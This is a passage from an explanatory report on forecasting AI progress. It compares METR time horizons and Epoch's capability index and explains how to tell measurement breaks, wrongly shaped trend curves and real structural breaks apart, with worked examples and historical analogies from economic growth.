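# How to tell a failed forecasting model from a real break in AI progress

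## What a trend forecast assumes and how it can fail

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster fits an equation to past measurements of some quantity, such as the computing power used to train the largest AI models, and extends it to a later date. The method needs no theory of why progress happens, so it is easy to use and hard to dispute while its forecasts are accurate. But without such a theory, the forecaster has little basis for explaining why a forecast failed.

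Sometimes a trend forecast fails, and a new AI model's measured result lies far from the trend line. The measurement may be wrong, the line may have been the wrong curve all along, with the mismatch only now large enough to see, or AI progress may really have changed pace. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, and you often can't tell from the chart alone which is right.

Statisticians call a fitted equation a "model". In this report, *trend model* means such an equation, and "model" alone always means an AI system such as GPT-5.

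### The series that forecasters extend

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, whose latest figures date from November 2026.

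At that rate compute grows 3,125-fold in five years, and on an ordinary chart the first three of those years would lie almost flat along the bottom. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic (log) scale, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Growth at a constant percentage rate then becomes a straight line:

log₂ y(t) = a + t/d

Here y is the quantity, t is time, a is the starting level and d is the *doubling time*, the time y takes to double. Fivefold growth a year means a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log 5 ≈ 5.2 months. Some authors write the same rate as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

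*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. If a better training method reaches last year's capability with a third of the compute, the gain is a "compute multiplier" of 3. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by that gain, so a developer who uses five times the compute with methods three times as efficient has fifteen times the effective compute. Researchers can't measure efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing the compute used to train models of equal capability from different years. Any error in measuring capability therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate.

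Forecasters usually measure AI capability with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores make poor trend lines because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Similarly, two strong models can both score close to 100% on an easy test, even if one is better. A single benchmark therefore distinguishes models only within a middle range of ability, which AI models now cross within years or even months. Two measures are meant to get around this problem, and much of the argument about AI trends concerns one or the other.

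### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a tool that tests trading strategies much faster takes eight hours.

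METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths in the later set of 228 tasks are such estimates.

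Next, METR runs the AI model on every task several times and marks each run as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the fall:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success drops with task length, and h is the number METR wants to estimate. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is called the *time horizon*. For example, a hypothetical model might have a horizon of one hour and β = 0.6, with logs to base 2. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the formula gives σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), a 77% chance of success. For a four-hour task, it gives 23%. The model's "80% time horizon" is about 12 minutes, a fifth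 of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

After estimating each model's time horizon, METR plots the log of the horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line through the *frontier models*, those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in fitting the horizons, so the exponential growth METR found is not built into the method.

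A two-hour time horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model usually works several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The task lengths reflect how long a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, would take, and someone who already knew the code would be quicker.

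The estimates are also rough. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) also found that replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives lowers the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%.

The slope of the trend is much firmer than any point on it. If METR's tasks happen to be easy ones for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, the whole line moves up, and the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic timing error of plausible size moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is awkward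 for anyone trying to interpret a surprise, because a surprise usually arrives as one new point. (Comparisons between models do somewhat better than the intervals suggest, since the models share much of the error.)

Long horizons are even harder to measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its 228-task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

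### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

Epoch AI's answer to saturated benchmarks is to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks and gives each model a single number. Its core is one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

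When a model has been tested on two benchmarks, its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and an older model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(1) is 73% and σ(−1) is 27%, the model's capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. Suppose a newer model has not been tested on the easy benchmark but scores 50% on the hard one. Its capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, which puts it 10 points above the older model. With enough overlaps like this, a chain of benchmarks can connect models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, together with their uncertainty.

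Benchmarks differ in slope, which is how sharply their scores rise as models improve. In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 145 to 150 should go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML but from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain would therefore look much larger to someone watching only ARC-AGI than to someone watching only WeirdML.

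Adding 100 to every C and every D doesn't change the predicted scores, so the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. METR's measure is in hours of human work, while the ECI's difficulty values are estimated from the AI models' own results. Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI can include many more benchmarks than METR's measure but is harder to interpret.

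Charts of the ECI use a linear scale. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, so a straight line on an ECI chart means exponential growth in horizons. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the frontier rising 14 points a year since *reasoning models* arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

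A single number can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored above the equation's prediction on a coding benchmark and below it on one that uses images.

### What has to stay the same

A *residual* is the gap between an observed value and the value the trend model predicts. On a log scale, we can measure it in doublings. If the model predicts a horizon of 8 hours and the observed horizon is 16, the residual is one doubling. Small residuals on both sides of the trend line are normal. A large residual, or a long run of residuals on the same side, suggests that an assumption behind the forecast no longer holds.

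A forecast assumes that the scale keeps its meaning. A *measurement break* is a change in the test, task pool or scoring that moves the numbers without a matching change in capability. For example, a new pool of tasks raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, though the model had not changed. A scale can also be uneven without anybody changing it. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as a thermometer does, and that talk of a "big leap" therefore assumes more than anyone knows.

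The forecast also assumes that the trend has a particular shape. *Misspecification* means that the trend model has the wrong curve or leaves out variables, so it fails even though the underlying process has not changed. A forecaster may fit a straight line on a log scale when growth is actually *superexponential*, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. One variety, *hyperbolic growth*, reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth may also follow an S-curve that will level off. All of these curves can look straight on a log scale over a short period. METR compared several shapes on data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR did not fit an S-curve, because when only the early part of the curve is available, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

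Finally, the forecast assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue. A *structural break* is a change, at a particular time, in the parameters of the process that generates the data. In the equation for a straight line, the parameters are a and d, and each can change separately. A change in a produces a *level shift*, a one-off jump after which progress resumes at the old rate. A change in d produces a *slope change*, a lasting change in the rate. The *breakpoint* is the date at which a forecaster allows the fitted trend to change.

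Some breaks in a trend can be foreseen. Epoch AI estimates that developers have made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends they will reach that limit around 2027. A forecast that only extrapolates past compute doesn't account for this limit. Developers may make up the difference with more chips, or compute growth may slow.

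That case also shows that the same slowdown can be accurately described as a structural break or as misspecification, depending on what the forecaster plots capability against. If compute growth does slow and capability slows with it, a chart of capability against date will show a break in the trend. A forecaster who plots capability against compute may see the same straight line as before, with the points closer together, and conclude that the date-based forecast left out a variable.

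### One series, several futures

An invented series makes the problem concrete. Eight frontier models come out at six-month intervals, with these time horizons:

| Release | Month | Measured horizon | Line with a six-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 min | 3.75 min |
| 2 | 6 | 8 min | 7.5 min |
| 3 | 12 | 14 min | 15 min |
| 4 | 18 | 28 min | 30 min |
| 5 | 24 | 56 min | 1 hour |
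| 6 | 30 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 7 | 36 | 4 hours 20 min | 4 hours |
| 8 | 42 | 16 hours | 8 hours |

The line passes within 10% of each of the first seven points, but the eighth point is at twice the line's value. What will the horizon be two years later, at month 66?

Suppose first that the testers changed the task pool just before the eighth release, and that the new tasks make every reading twice what the old tasks would have given. Capability has stayed on the trend line, so the eighth model's true figure is 8 hours in the old units, and two years (four doublings) later the figure will be 128 hours. The forecast is the same if the eighth reading was a fluke.

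Growth could also have been speeding up all along, with no sudden change at month 42. A smooth curve passes within 20% of all eight points if its doubling time shrinks from about eight and a half months at the start to about four at the eighth release. That gap is well within the error of a real time horizon. Extending the curve forward gives about 1,460 hours.

A real break allows two forecasts for the horizon two years after the eighth release. If a discovery doubled the horizon once and progress then returned to its old pace, the forecast is 256 hours. If the doubling time fell from six months to three after the seventh release, the horizon doubled twice from the trend line's 4 hours to reach 16 hours at the eighth. Eight more doublings over the next two years would bring it to 4,096 hours.

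| Explanation | Horizon at month 66 | In working months of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement break | 128 hours (256 on the new tasks) | 0.8 |
| Structural break: level shift | 256 hours | 1.5 |
| Misspecification: accelerating curve | about 1,460 hours | 9 |
| Structural break: slope change | 4,096 hours | 25 |

The lowest and highest forecasts use the same eight numbers but differ by a factor of 32. The measurement break and the level shift would produce the same line on the chart from month 42 onward, since both double every later reading. To tell them apart, someone has to test the older models on the new tasks. A ninth release would be of limited help. It should measure 32 hours under either of those two explanations, about 40 under the accelerating curve and 64 under the slope change, and an error of a factor of two in either direction covers that whole range.

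A similar case occurred in early 2026. When the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made predictions in January, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, where the old trend would have given between six and seven for that date. The model had come out only two and a half months after the previous record holder. Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included both the old trend's value and values ten times as high.

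Confusing a slope change with a faulty test can do harm in both directions. Many AI developers have promised to tie their safety measures to what their models can do, so a developer who mistakes a slope change for a faulty test will have those measures ready far too late. If governments and companies make the opposite mistake, they may spend heavily on an emergency that is years away. The range is as wide in real forecasts as in invented ones. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures timelines forecast, a single parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

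## The view that the measuring instrument changed

When a point is off the trend line, the forecaster knows only that a test result was surprising. The result depends on the AI model, the tasks, the scoring rule and the people who supplied the human times. A change in any of the last three can bend the line even if AI progress continues as before. AI researchers were debating this possibility well before METR published its first chart.

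### The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers in 2022 could predict a language model's *loss*, its average error in guessing the next word, quite accurately from the model's size. But on some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply at a certain size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By that definition, trend forecasts that extrapolate from smaller models' scores cannot predict an emergent ability.

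Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. Suppose an answer takes L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent. If the scorer gives credit only when every step is right, then

probability of a correct answer = pᴸ

| Accuracy per step (p) | Correct 5-step answers | Correct 20-step answers |
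|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises evenly from row to row in the table, but almost all the gain on 20-step answers comes in the last two rows. On a test with 200 questions, the first three models would most likely score zero, and a researcher would conclude that they lacked the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family credit for each correct digit in arithmetic problems, the jump became a gradual rise. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that any pass mark can produce the same effect, even without long answers, because a hidden score that rises smoothly still crosses the mark at one particular moment.

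Other researchers found jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. It replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave the correct option, and with the squared error of its probabilities. Both measures still changed abruptly once the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models from many random starting points to do addition. The results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous measure of error.

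The measure Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps can also miss a rise that most people would call a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score divides the total rise, 85 points, by the median step, 10 points, to give 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, despite the rise from 20% to 90%.

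Sometimes users care about the all-or-nothing score. A bank transfer fails if only 19 of its 20 steps are right. In such cases, the jump in the table is a real jump in the model's usefulness, even though nothing changed suddenly inside the model. A forecaster with access to p should extrapolate p and then convert the forecast into pᴸ.

METR also marks each run as a pass or a fail, but it uses tasks of many lengths, which spreads out the threshold effect. If a model completes each step with a constant probability p, its success rate falls to 50% at a length of ln 2 / (−ln p) steps, or roughly 0.69/(1 − p). That's 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Real models don't fail at a constant rate per step. GPT-5, for example, always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. Still, the formula explains how horizons can grow exponentially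 while accuracy per step barely seems to change.

### New tasks and a steeper line

In January 2026, METR changed the set of tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold.

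The models themselves were the same ones as before:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

METR's new time-horizon estimates are lower for the early models and higher for the later ones, so the trend is steeper. Over the 29 months from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the old tasks give 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months, and the new tasks give 5.9, or one every 4.9 months. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but found that this affected the estimates much less than the change in tasks did. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing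 them.

This is a clear case of a measurement break that changed a slope, but the change was small compared with the acceleration people were arguing about. On the old tasks, the doubling time was already 109 days for models since 2024, against 196 days for the whole period from 2019. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* presented the January update as news of faster progress, about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling time of 110 days, almost the same as the rate already measured on the old tasks.

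The scale may also explain part of the larger change, from 196 days to 109. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and models crossed that range in 2024. On METR's new tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) has a horizon of about 5 minutes and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has one of about 57 minutes. That's 3.5 doublings in nine months, and 2.6 of them are below the 30-minute mark, where a small gain in ability is enough to double the horizon. This can't explain growth since then, because Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty rises almost in step with the log of human time outside that range.

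### Why the slope survives bad human times

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it rests on one or two people or on an expert's guess. Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more time to finish.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler propagated these uncertainties into the horizon estimates. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time still changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how quickly they double.

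Even the systematic timing error that moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace METR would misdate any given horizon by about four months. That's a modest error for a forecast, but it makes the horizon almost useless as a description of one model.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If stronger people did the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating the pace of progress. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks. The measured lengths are about nine doublings apart, but they would be about ten apart if equally skilled people had done both. The true doubling time would then be about 10% shorter than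 the measured one.

The same error distorts the doubling time more over a short range. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes only four doublings. If METR has overestimated the length of its 16-hour tasks by a factor of two, the real gain was three doublings, and the doubling time should be a third longer. Such an error is plausible because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January pool and estimated the rest. Thomas Kwa of METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to trust the slope since 2019, but much less reason to trust a recent change in it.

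### What happens when the test runs out of hard tasks

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models can solve nearly all its tasks. Saturation looks like a slowdown on an ordinary percentage score, because scores bunch up near 100%, or somewhat lower if the test contains faulty questions, however fast the models are improving. A time horizon has no such ceiling, and near saturation it can make progress look faster than it is.

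If a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has little data near the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%, and none beyond it, so METR estimates that length by extending the fitted curve. Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks. Its estimated success rate would fall to 50% at about ten hours if the curve's slope β is 0.6, but at nearly fourteen hours if β is 0.5.

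The slope of the fitted success curve depends partly on how the model does on very easy tasks. A steep curve implies almost certain success on them, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

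Other choices in the analysis also matter most for the strongest models. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a mistaken penalty on steep curves, and removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

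METR's estimates of task length are also noisy. The largest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be too large, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. One correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. An error like this bends the trend line upward at the end, as a real acceleration would.

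The correction could even explain most of the surprise of early 2026. The old trend predicted a time horizon of between six and seven hours for Opus 4.6, so a true horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes would have been little surprise. However, METR puts little weight on the exact correction. For frontier models generally, it couldn't rule out either no reduction in the time horizon or a 60% reduction.

It would be hard to attribute all of the apparent progress to curve fitting, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on where a curve crosses 50%. Cotra points out that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months, though these projects were unusually well specified.

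The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. By the time the new tasks are ready, models may already be able to complete them.

### METR's longer tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), compared with 109 days on METR's first task pool and 89 on its second. The three figures cover different periods and models, so they don't show that progress slowed after January. But if the fast pace had been a quirk of one task pool, it should have disappeared with a new pool, and all three doubling times are much shorter than the old figure of about seven months.

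It's a mistake to join the new figures to the old ones, because the November tasks are harder, and a horizon of 27 hours on them may well represent a bigger advance than 27 hours on the old tasks. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. On a plot of just those two figures, the horizon would double only 1.2 times in nine months, and AI progress would appear to have slowed sharply.

All three pools consist mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check. This is a weakness because developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice on the kind of work that METR finds easiest to measure. Switching from one pool to another can't reveal this bias, because all three share it.

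The November update therefore also covered work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a forecaster can't tell how fast that improvement is from a doubling time for checkable tasks. Choosing a research direction is more like scoring philosophical arguments than like coding.

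### Ramez Naam's comparison with real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published by the writer Ramez Naam (2026) a day after METR's update, argued that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in actual jobs. Naam compared task lengths at an 80% success rate, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

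Naam also makes a more dramatic comparison, in which the best models' extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours in September was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. But METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours, which come from converting ECI scores into METR's units. METR's own best figure in November was 27 hours at *50%* success, and in its original study the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, METR's results imply an 80% horizon of about five to seven hours. Much of the 133-fold gap is therefore an error in the extrapolation, but five to seven hours is still more than twenty times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

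The size of Naam's gap is less surprising given the kind of tasks METR uses. They are self-contained, a program scores them, and the human completion times come from newcomers rather than a company's own researchers. METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It has also found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Naam's gap is about as large as differences METR had already reported between kinds of work.

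The 80% threshold makes the comparison even harsher. Naam lists "impossible tasks" among the objections to the argument. Suppose that 15% of staff requests can't be done at all, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long as if every request were possible. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.

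Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do three days of someone's job. But a gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work doesn't show whether AI is also improving more slowly at real work. If the gap stays at 33-fold, or about five doublings, then at METR's pace performance on real work follows the same trend 18 months late. METR's comparison of different domains likewise found very different horizons but similar exponential trends.

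Naam's evidence for a growing gap covers four months, in which METR's trend would predict only slightly more than one doubling. It takes very good data to tell one doubling from half a doubling, and OpenAI's other figures suggest faster growth. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in March and 46% in October. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that increase corresponds to about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. A shallower curve would imply faster growth. Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% could still be correct if agents are getting better at long tasks while their failure rate on short ones barely falls.

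But the internal data have a measurement problem of their own, because the task pool changes with every new assignment. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also learn which jobs agents are good at and assign them more of those, which would exaggerate progress. OpenAI could find out whether the tasks became harder or easier for agents by running its March models on a sample of October's tasks.

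## The view that the curve had the wrong shape

Even if every measurement is sound, a surprising result may come only from misspecification, meaning that the forecaster chose a curve with the wrong shape. In that case the underlying trend in AI progress has not changed, and the forecaster needs a better equation.

### What the calendar stands in for

Developers improve AI models by buying more chips, finding better training methods and collecting better data, so a trend line plotted against dates works only while those inputs grow steadily.

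The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), which attacked the large statistical models that governments then used to plan policy. In those models, higher inflation went with lower unemployment. Lucas argued that this trade-off depended on what workers and firms expected. If a government kept inflation high on purpose, workers and firms would come to expect it and raise wages and prices to match, and unemployment would no longer fall. A curve fitted to the old data would then fail, even though workers and firms had only applied the same reasoning to a different policy.

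For AI, the argument takes two equations:

log₂ H = c + b log₂ E

log₂ E = k + gt

H is the time horizon, E is effective compute and t is time in years. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a straight line against time, with a doubling time of 1/(bg) years. If b is 0.5 and effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, g is 4 and horizons double every six months. If that growth slows to fourfold a year, g falls to 2 and the doubling time becomes a year. A forecaster who fits horizons against dates alone will find a structural break, even though b, the link between compute and capability, hasn't changed.

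*METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny part of developers' spending on compute and so could grow much faster than the total. Suppose its share starts at 1%, and developers multiply the compute they use for it by 20 each year while total compute grows fivefold. The share is 4% after one year, 16% after two and 64% after three, and then reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. For this reason, the essay forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in METR's November figures, so the slowdown hasn't appeared, though the forecast period has another year to run.

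Explanations like this are easy to invent after a forecast has failed, because some input has always changed. They are much more credible when, like this one, they name the input and the date beforehand. Lucas's argument also counts against the larger trend model, because b depends on what developers choose to train their models to do, which may change when compute gets scarce or a new kind of customer appears.

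### Economic growth as one curve or several

A forecaster can have the right variables and still choose the wrong curve. The simplest hyperbola is

y = K/(T − t)

where T is the date at which y becomes infinite. Its growth rate at any moment is 1/(T − t), and each doubling takes half of the time that remains.

| Years before the limit | Growth rate per year | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
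| 100 | 1% | 50 years |
| 50 | 2% | 25 years |
| 10 | 10% | 5 years |
| 5 | 20% | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 50% | 1 year |

Almost all of a hyperbola's growth comes just before the limit. Suppose a forecaster has ten years of data, from 30 to 20 years before the limit. An exponential drawn through the first and last points stays within about 2% of the hyperbola between those points, and hardly any real series is accurate enough to show a gap that small. Fifteen years after the data end, the hyperbola has grown fourfold and the exponential 1.8-fold.

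Economists have used the same curve to describe the whole of human history. Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), used population estimates going back a million years and found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, and better technology lets the same land feed more people. A growth rate proportional to size produces the hyperbola above. On this account the industrial revolution needs no special cause, since the same feedback had been operating since the Stone Age. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a more general version with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, which Roodman took as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast.

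Robin Hanson had fitted much the same history with a sequence of exponentials in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). World output doubled about every 220,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every six years or so under industry. The growth rate was steady within each period and jumped by a factor of more than a hundred between periods. Hanson suggested that another jump might bring a doubling time measured in days. If Hanson is right rather than Kremer, someone living under farming could have measured growth perfectly for a thousand years and had no warning of industry.

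The two accounts disagree most about the farming era, when the growth rate either rose slowly or stayed constant, and the data for that era are very poor. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that much of the early record is guesswork and that the case for a hyperbola depends heavily on the industrial period. Historical estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put the world's population in AD 1 at 170 to 400 million. If it was 450 million in 1500, the average growth rate in between was 0.008% to 0.065% a year, an eightfold range that is consistent with both Kremer's account and Hanson's.

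Recent population data are far better, and they don't fit the hyperbola. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published nearly the same curve in *Science* and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. The growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s, because people had fewer children as they got richer. Unlike Kremer's fuller theory, the bare curve didn't allow for that, so it described centuries of data quite well but was useless near 2026.

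### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

People had the same argument about AI in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. A supporting forecast estimated when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes. It gave 40–45% probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

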